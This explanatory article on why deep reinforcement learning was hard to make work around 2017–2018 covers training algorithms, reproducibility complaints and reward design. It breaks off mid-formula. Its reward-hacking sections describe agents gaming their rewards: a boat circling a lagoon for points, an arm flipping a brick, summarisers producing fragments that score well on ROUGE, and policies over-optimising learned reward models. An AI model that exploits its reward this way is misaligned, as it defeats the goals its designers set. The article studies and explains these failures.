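# Why deep reinforcement learning was hard to get working: the practitioner complaints of 2017–2018 and what became of them

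## How deep reinforcement learning is trained, and who complained about it

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. It drew wide attention in the 2010s, when the company DeepMind used it to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and later in its Go-playing program AlphaGo. Other projects used it to teach simulated robots to run. In 2017 and 2018, several people who worked with deep RL published accounts of problems that these demonstrations had not shown. Training often failed. When it succeeded, it sometimes produced behaviour nobody wanted, and running the same program again could give quite a different result. Both the method and the immature tools of the time might have contributed to these problems, but in 2018 nobody could cleanly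 separate their effects.

### The training loop

An agent in deep RL follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The policy is a neural network whose weights start out random, so its first actions are close to random. In HalfCheetah, for example, the agent controls a simulated two-legged body that can only move forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. At each step the network receives the positions and speeds of the body's joints and outputs six numbers, the forces to apply. The simulator then returns a new observation and a reward, which in HalfCheetah is essentially forward speed. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely, then collects new experience with the updated policy. Blopig's *An Introduction to the Basics of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes this loop as "take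 actions, get rewards, increase likelihood of high reward actions".

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in one episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 37% of its face value.

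An episode may contain a thousand actions, and it is hard to tell from its return which of them were good. Most algorithms therefore train a value estimate alongside the policy. This estimate, usually made by a second network, predicts the return the policy will collect from a given state onwards. If the prediction is 50 and the agent goes on to collect 60, the action it took looks better than the policy's usual choice by 10. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines this difference, the advantage, as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return when the policy picks the action.

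The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, written out here as an average over a batch of $N$ steps:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step $t$, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of that action. The gradient term points towards weights that make the action more probable. Multiplying by the advantage keeps that direction for a good action and reverses it for a bad one.

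A run is one complete training of an agent. Many parts of a run are random, including the initial weights, the actions the policy samples, and often the body's starting position. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two runs can share the same code and settings and differ only in the seed. The settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the size of the network, and someone has to choose them before training starts.

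This training is harder than supervised learning because the agent gets less feedback. In supervised learning, the method behind image classifiers, a network trains on a fixed set of examples labelled with the right answers. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog receives the correct label, but an agent that pushes with its back leg receives only one number, which doesn't show what reward pushing with the front leg would have brought. Szepesvári (2018) treats this partial feedback as the feature that separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

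The data also differ. A classifier trains on the same good photographs however badly it performs, but in reinforcement learning the policy's own behaviour produces the data. A HalfCheetah that keeps falling on its face gathers experience of lying on its face and has little else to learn from. Most of the complaints of 2017 and 2018 stem from one or both of these differences.

### The tests and the algorithms

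Researchers of the period compared their algorithms mainly on two families of tests. In one, the Atari games, the agent sees the screen, works the controls and receives the game's score as reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a single method that beat humans on three of seven games but failed badly where rewards were sparse, meaning that they came only once the agent had achieved something difficult. Later papers used 49 or 57 games. Because the score served as the reward, researchers did not have to invent one, and every laboratory used the same one.

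The other family runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its bodies include HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and Reacher, a two-segment arm that has to touch a target. The agent reads joint positions and speeds directly, so it does not have to learn to interpret images. HalfCheetah is fairly stable, but Hopper is not, because a fall ends the episode early and cuts off all further reward.

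Three algorithms recur in the complaints, and two of them address the same weakness of the policy gradient. The gradient comes from states that the old policy visited. Once the weights change, the agent visits other states, and the estimate goes stale. A small enough step is safe, but the gradient does not indicate how small. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits the step. Schulman and colleagues proved that, if the advantages are exact,

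$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where η is the true expected return and $L$ the estimate built on the old policy's states. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, here at the state where they differ most, and ε is the size of the largest advantage. Raising the right-hand side at every update guarantees that the policy never gets worse.

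With γ = 0.99, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times ε, so the penalty permits only tiny steps. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a cap on the average divergence, which gives up the strict guarantee. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that the method still tended to improve steadily "with little tuning of hyperparameters". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains the approach by noting that limiting the change in the policy also limits the change in the states it visits.

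PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a simpler method designed to have the same effect. For each action, it compares the new probability with the old one and, in the usual setting, removes any incentive to push their ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores on seven MuJoCo tasks so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without the limit averaged −0.39 because its policy on HalfCheetah became far worse than random.

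Unlike TRPO and PPO, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, then adjusts the policy network's action in whichever direction raises that value. It also reuses old experience stored in memory, while the other two methods collect a new batch for each round of updates.

Researchers still build on these ideas. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from TRPO's bound in RLVR, where language models train on tasks whose answers a program can check.

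### The accounts

The first complaints came as experiments. Riashat Islam and Peter Henderson of McGill University in Montreal had noticed that published scores for the same algorithm on the same task disagreed widely, which made it hard to tell whether a new method beat an old one. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying one setting at a time. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), a larger group from McGill and the Microsoft laboratory Maluuba, followed within the year with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They added PPO and ACKTR and tested separately for the effects of hyperparameters, seeds, environments and code. They aimed to improve reporting and wrote as supporters of the field's rapid growth. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, cited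 the paper in his newsletter for its finding that random seeds determine a huge part of an agent's final performance.

Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, published on 14 February 2018, made the complaints famous. Irpan worked on robotics at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and had been at Google since leaving university (*Five Years*, 2020). The essay opens with an earlier Facebook post in which he said that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't. He added, "I think this is right at least 70% of the time." He based the figure on his impression from conversations and had not counted cases.

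The word "yet" in the title was meant seriously. "If I didn't believe in reinforcement learning, I wouldn't be working on it," Irpan wrote. He wanted newcomers to know what they were getting into, and he thought the field would move faster if its members agreed on the problems instead of each rediscovering them. The essay makes seven complaints:

- Deep RL needs enormous amounts of experience.
- Where only the final performance matters, other methods often do better.
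- It usually needs a reward function.
- A good reward function is hard to design.
- Even with a good reward, the policy can get stuck in a local optimum, a poor behaviour that no small change improves.
- A policy that works may have fitted itself to quirks of its environment.
- The results are unstable and hard to reproduce.

Irpan illustrated the first point with Rainbow DQN, a strong Atari agent of the time. It needed about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, to reach human-level performance on the median game. Most people pick up these games in minutes. The simple MuJoCo bodies took between 100,000 and 10 million steps. A laboratory can collect that much experience in a game, but doing so is harder with a physical robot, which moves in real time and wears out.

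The comparison with other methods is less fair to deep RL. Tassa and colleagues controlled MuJoCo bodies well in 2012 without any training, by planning each movement inside the simulator, and ordinary tree search outscored a deep RL agent on Atari. Both methods used a perfect model of the world, which the learning agents lacked. Irpan conceded that the comparison was unfair but replied that sometimes people just want the thing to work. That is a fair point about engineering, though it counts against deep RL only where such a model exists.

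An agent that had mastered one Atari game could not generalise to another. Irpan described a policy from his own research that learned to play a simple two-player game very well against a perfect opponent, but did worse against an imperfect one whose moves had not appeared in training.

Irpan also guessed that the instability comes from the training loop. The agent gathers its data as it learns, and its only supervision is a single number. A policy that happens to find good examples early therefore improves much faster than one that doesn't, and a policy that finds none in time may end up learning nothing. Irpan acknowledged that the essay draws mostly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, and that it usually cites papers for their failures and leaves out their successes. It is therefore good evidence that capable researchers ran into these failures, but poor evidence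 of how often they did.

Himanshu Sahni published another critical essay the same month. In April, Matthew Rahtz (2018), who was closer to the position of Irpan's intended reader, published *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. It described a side project to rebuild a system by OpenAI and DeepMind that learned from human feedback instead of a hand-written reward. Rahtz hoped to improve at machine learning and allowed three months, meant as a pessimistic estimate. The project took eight months and about $850 of rented computing. Getting the code to work on even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation. Rahtz advised readers to expect to get stuck for weeks at a time, as on a mathematics problem, with no trail of clues to follow.

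These accounts agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Irpan's section on reproducibility summarises Henderson and colleagues, and Rahtz quotes that summary. The two McGill papers share authors and report one seed experiment with identical statistics. The independent, first-hand evidence consists of the McGill measurements, Irpan's own failed runs at Google and Rahtz's eight-month project. Irpan also quoted a comment that Andrej Karpathy had left on the website Hacker News while working at OpenAI, which said that supervised learning "wants to work" whereas "RL must be forced to work".

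### The reception

Irpan spent 53 hours on the essay and was not prepared for the response. He reported in *Three Years Later* (2018) that it had drawn 145,502 views by mid-August, about 44 times as many as his next most popular post of the year. In *Blog Posts and Research Papers*, he attributed its popularity to the fact that most people already agreed with the message but very few had written it down. He chose a blog post because, he argued, readers expect a paper to back every claim with evidence, which makes it a poor place for an opinion about the state of a field. The essay also reached people outside research. One learner in a fast.ai forum thread, *Reinforcement Learning does not work yet*, had collected books and courses on the subject but gave up on studying it within half an hour of reading the essay and a tweet by Karpathy.

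Deep RL attracted interest partly because it assumes very little about a task beyond a reward, so in principle one algorithm could learn anything. Irpan called it "one of the closest things that looks anything like AGI", artificial general intelligence, and said that this dream fuelled billions of dollars of funding. William Vorhies, whom Curated SQL quotes in *A Pessimistic View Of The State Of Deep Learning*, described it in nearly the same terms. The weeks of adjustment needed for each simulated body were at odds with that hope. Irpan remained interested in general intelligence, and the list of posts in *Nine Years* (2024) includes one on AI timelines and one on switching to AI safety.

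Specialists disagreed. Two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion, a university in Israel, replied with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, which argued that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, among them sample efficiency, missing reward functions and poor local optima. Another post on the same Technion site, *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, supports the pessimists' view that the method basically works only with huge amounts of data and on problems where overfitting to the test does no harm.

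## How hand-written rewards were exploited

An agent needs a reward to learn from, and in 2017 a researcher usually wrote it as a formula in the simulator's code and kept it fixed for the whole run. Irpan thought the hard part was writing a reward that encouraged the right behaviour and that an agent could still learn from.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward for a robot arm stacking one brick on another might be 1 while the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This describes the task accurately but gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. An arm that moves at random will almost never stack the bricks, so nearly every episode returns 0. The estimated advantages are then 0 as well, and so is the policy gradient.

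A shaped reward includes extra terms for apparent progress, such as moving the fingers closer to the brick, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first clumsy movements. But the agent may find a way to collect that extra reward without finishing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tested how much reward shaping a simulated arm needs to learn to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They used an extended version of DDPG and compared four rewards, training ten agents with each. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds.

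| Reward | Pays for | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stacked bricks (1) | Nothing |
| Grasp | The same, plus a lifted brick (0.25) | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | The same, plus fingers at the brick (0.125) | To grasp sooner, but not to stack |
| Full | The same, plus smooth payments for getting closer | The whole task |

The agents finished the task only when they were rewarded along nearly the whole way to the goal. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports something similar for a simulated hand. Training with a sparse reward mostly failed. Reward shaping got one algorithm to start learning, but DDPG still struggled, and the learned movements looked unnatural.

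The dilemma persists. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it in similar terms, as a choice between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned and ones that are well aligned but hard to optimise. Rewards written by language models can have either problem. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the rewards that one such system, Eureka, produced for 20 manipulation tasks and found that 21.2% gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% let the agent score highly while failing the task.

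### The boat race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

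The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as high a score.

The post at first annoyed Irpan, because he thought it blindingly obvious that a wrong reward leads to strange behaviour. He changed his mind when he looked for his own examples and found none as compelling. The score could safely serve as the reward in the Atari games, because scoring was the aim. But an agent can score well in CoastRunners without achieving the game's aim, which OpenAI noticed only after training one.

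### The brick-stacking arm

Popov and colleagues eventually got their arm to stack bricks. The full reward that worked, with the conditions put into words, was:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked}\\
0.25 + 0.25\,r_{S2} & \text{if brick 1 is lifted but not stacked}\\
0.125 & \text{if the fingers are at brick 1 but have not lifted it}\\
0.125\,r_{S1} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
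$$

$$
r_{S1} = 1 - \tanh^2\!\big(w_1\lVert s^{B1}-s^{P}\rVert\big), \qquad
r_{S2} = 1 - \tanh^2\!\big(w_2\lVert s^{B1}-s^{B2}\rVert\big)
$$

Here $s^{B1}$ is the centre of the first brick, $s^P$ the point where the fingertips would meet, and $s^{B2}$ the target position for the first brick, just above the second. Both smooth terms are near 0 when the distance is large and rise to 1 as it shrinks to zero.

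The formula has five terms, three for completed stages and two for distance. It has fourteen hand-chosen constants: five reward amounts, two distance weights, and seven thresholds that define when a brick counts as reached, lifted or stacked. Irpan guessed from the number of terms and coefficients that designing it had taken "a lot" of time.

Popov and colleagues list three ways in which earlier versions of the reward failed. With one, the arm learned a grip from which it could not stack. With another, the arm held on to the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third case, the arm flipped the brick over. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height, measured from "the wrong reference point". Irpan identifies this point as the brick's bottom face, as do Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues in *Specification gaming* (2020).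 Turning the brick upside down raises that face without the arm having to grasp anything.

Designers usually found such mistakes by training an agent and watching what it did. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked the teams behind published driving agents how they had designed their rewards. All eight that described their process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Irpan, who had also tuned rewards this way, called it an unfulfilling fight and never felt he had learnt anything from it.

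### Summaries that scored well and read badly

The boat and the arm were both simulated, but the same thing happened with text. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a network at the software company Salesforce to summarise news articles. Researchers commonly score summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures of how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

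Supervised training cannot raise ROUGE directly, because the score does not change smoothly with the network's weights. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each finished summary, so Paulus and colleagues used it to further train a network they had already trained on human summaries, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling words and another by always choosing the most likely word. If the sampled summary scored higher, the update made its words more probable.

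They then gave 100 test articles to human raters. Five people marked each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

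Training with reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries, which often broke into fragments towards the end. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58, although it was mostly in complete sentences. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in the middle of a sentence.

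Salesforce fixed this by keeping some supervised training, which favours sentences like the ones people write. This lowered the ROUGE-1 score slightly but produced the summaries that raters liked best. It worked because Salesforce had almost 290,000 articles with human summaries to train on. Nobody has a comparable collection of correct movements for a new robot arm.

### Three stories Irpan had heard

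Irpan's essay also contains three anecdotes that people still repeat. He acknowledged hearing them second-hand from other researchers, and he had not seen video of any of them.

A researcher trained a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand ignored the hammer and punched the nail. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. A friend of Irpan's wanted a simulated arm to reach a point above a table, but had defined the point relative to the table and had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target landed next to the end of the arm.

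In the third story, a coworker trained an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful inside the room and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once, a policy Irpan called suicidal.

Irpan found all three anecdotes plausible because deep RL had gone wrong for him so often. The documented cases also make them easy to believe, but none of the three comes with code, numbers or a paper that anyone could check.

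### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The problem is older than deep learning. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. Four positions lie in a row, and beyond the last is a goal with a reward of 100. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a step forwards adds a bonus of 3. A step forwards therefore gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back. If it does this for long enough, it collects more than the goal's reward. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem, because a round trip then gives −2, as it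 did before the bonus was added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a score. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof that this does no harm takes one line. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

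$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the next, and so on, leaving only the first and last terms. The last term is 0 if Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end. In a task that never ends, it tends to 0 provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every return then changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, the starting state does not depend on the policy, so the change is the same for all policies and the best one remains the best.

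Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment unless the designer knows more about how that environment behaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common explanation of the result. Single steps of a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but the agent cannot raise its total by going round the loop.

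The arm's reward lacked this form because it added reward on every step spent in a good state and never subtracted it later. Suppose a raised bottom face earns 0.25 per step. If the arm flips the brick and leaves it there for 100 steps, it collects 25. With Φ = 0.25 for the same state and γ = 0.99, it would instead receive 0.2475 for the flip, then lose 0.0025 on every step that the brick stayed flipped and 0.25 when the episode ended. Discounted, these sum to exactly zero, so the arm would gain nothing by flipping the brick, although the reference point would still be wrong.

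The boat's reward had the same defect. The boat earned points each time it hit a target and lost none when it returned to the same place. A potential that measured distance along the course would have given no net reward for a lap of the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as shaping that was not potential-based. That description fits the defect, but the theorem applies to shaping added to an existing task reward. In CoastRunners the points were the whole reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing the race that a potential could have preserved.

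### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The condition on the end of an episode is easy to miss. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that shaping can change the best policy if episodes can end in states with arbitrary potentials. For example, if an episode ends at a doorway with a high potential, the agent receives a shaping reward for entering it, and there is no next step to cancel that reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts the episode short.

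A harmless potential may not help the agent learn. Klassen explains that the ideal Φ is the return the best policy would collect from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. Even the ideal Φ can fail, depending on the agent's initial value estimates. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, it makes the shaped reward 0 for a correct move and negative for a wrong one. Müller and Kudenko found that an agent whose value estimates all started at 0 learned the route quickly, while agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 finds every action worse than it estimated, so it keeps switching until it has tried them all. An agent that starts at −1 can rate the first poor action it tries above good ones it has not tried.

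The starting estimates matter so much because potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a simple learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start at Φ. The potential is therefore a hint about where to look first. This hint has helped little in robotics so far. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed on a simulated running humanoid, though the shaping terms were easier to tune. It also notes that most successful robots learned from ordinary shaping without the guarantee.

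The theorem also doesn't help when the task reward itself is wrong. If Paulus and colleagues had added a potential to ROUGE, the fragmented summaries would still have outranked the readable ones by as much. Standard benchmarks have this problem too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the hand-written walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine got more than 75% of the available reward, and both raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the researchers, so this is a small study. But the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. Since these two policies involved no training, the fault must lie in the reward.

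Writing the reward carefully cannot remove the risk entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a stand-in reward that ranks policies differently from the true one can always be gamed, unless one of the two is constant. This means that some change of policy raises the stand-in reward while lowering the true one, but the proof does not show whether training will find it.

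### Wrong rewards and local optima

Irpan's account doesn't make clear what went wrong with the agent that walked out of the room, though the agent seems to have exploited its reward as the boat did. To see why the cause is unclear, suppose that each step gives a reward of -1, the goal is 15 steps away, an exit is 2 steps away, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

| | Goal worth 10 | Goal worth 50 |
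|---|---|---|
| Leave by the exit | −2 | −2 |
| Walk straight to the goal | −5 | 35 |
| Look for the goal as a beginner | about −99 | about −99 |

If reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, leaving is the best policy. The agent has solved the problem it was given, but the reward is wrong. The designer has to change the reward, for example by raising it above 13 for reaching the goal or by adding a penalty for leaving.

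If the goal is worth 50, the reward is fine, because walking to the goal earns 35 and no other policy does as well. But an untrained agent doesn't know the way. Suppose it wanders for the full 100 steps in 99 episodes out of 100 and reaches the goal by the direct route once. It averages (99 × −100 + 35) / 100, or about −99, far worse than the −2 it gets by leaving. It would have to succeed in about 73% of its attempts before searching scored better than leaving. Once it has learned to leave after two steps, it is stuck in a local optimum, because it never gets far enough to practise reaching the goal.

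Both agents go through almost the same experience and end up with the same behaviour, so the designer cannot tell from a video of one walking out of the room which mistake to look for. The designer can find out by working out the return of the intended behaviour, by hand or from a scripted policy, and comparing it with the agent's return. If the agent's return is higher, the reward is wrong, and if it is lower, the training has failed.

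By this test the boat's reward was wrong, since circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing the race. ROUGE was also wrong as a reward for summaries. Among the summaries the network could write, worse ones got higher scores, even though a copy of the human summary would have scored highest.

The flipped brick is a less clear case of reward hacking, although it has become a standard example. In the final version of the reward, an arm that had lifted the brick without stacking it could earn at most 0.5 per step, or 75 in an episode. Policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If the rewards were already set this way when the arm learned to flip the brick, stacking was still the best policy, and the wrong reference point had only created a local optimum where learning got stuck. The arm that did not let go of its brick may have been stuck in the same way. Irpan considered reward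 hacking the exception and poor local optima much more common.

The remedies differ. An agent in a trap needs better experience, which it can get without any change to the reward. Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along the path of an arm that could already stack bricks, and every agent then learned the task within a million steps from the plain sparse reward alone. The agent in the room would also benefit from starting a step or two from a goal worth 50. If the goal were worth 10, starting near it would teach the agent the route, but from its usual place it would still do better to leave.

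Better algorithms do not fix a wrong reward. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected about 60 examples of exploited rewards by 2020, argue that better algorithms can make the problem worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. Improved tools might therefore help agents escape local optima, but they could not be expected to stop agents from exploiting wrong rewards.

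## Attempts to replace the hand-written reward

Since 2017 researchers have tried to replace the hand-written reward by training networks to predict what people prefer, having language models write the reward code, and using programs that mark an agent's answers right or wrong. The results help to show whether reward design was hard only because the tools were poor. If reward hacking came only from people writing formulas badly, a better way of producing the reward should have ended it.

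### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as few of the 200 steps hungry as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

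Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Under this reward the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, because a hungry agent that isn't thirsty earns 0.3 at every step. The participant had ranked the four states by how good it was to be in them. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The reward for the arm that kept holding its brick had the same flaw.

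Although every algorithm available to the participants could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, 97% of them added shaping.

Participants also tended to fit the reward to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, though some of the 15 may have picked the wrong reward from those they had tried.

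In a larger test without participants, Booth and colleagues trained a simple learning agent on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agent avoided hunger. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also ranked 107 rewards written by the participants under four algorithms. The most similar pair of algorithms, PPO and A2C, had a correlation of only 0.25, and most pairs showed no agreement. This is one toy task, but it suggests that comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned with one of them is unfair.

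### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training system around this fact, the one Rahtz later reproduced. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every step a predicted reward $\hat r$, which depends on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$, and adds these up over each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

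$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. If the person chooses clip 2 instead, training lowers clip 1's sum and raises clip 2's. Meanwhile, an ordinary algorithm such as TRPO trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the policy's new behaviour provides new clips to compare.

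Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robot tasks whose real reward they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The 1,400 comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward, so they contained no information that the real reward lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the model assigns positive rewards to whatever behaviour usually comes before a high reward.

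Human judgement sometimes helped even more. On Ant, a four-legged body, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The hand-written reward's own bonus for staying upright was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car. People tended to favour any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their judgements outscored one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own points.

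The method also saved labour. Hopper learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a formula, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing in one Atari run. However, each result with human comparisons rests on a single run, and team members made the comparisons for the backflip and for two of the eight robot tasks. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than training on the real one.

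The learned reward also went wrong when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had captured only part of the aim. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces this problem, because people can then see the odd behaviour and mark it down.

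In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can train against a learned reward before it gets worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then used PPO to train the language model to raise a small model's score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

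For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

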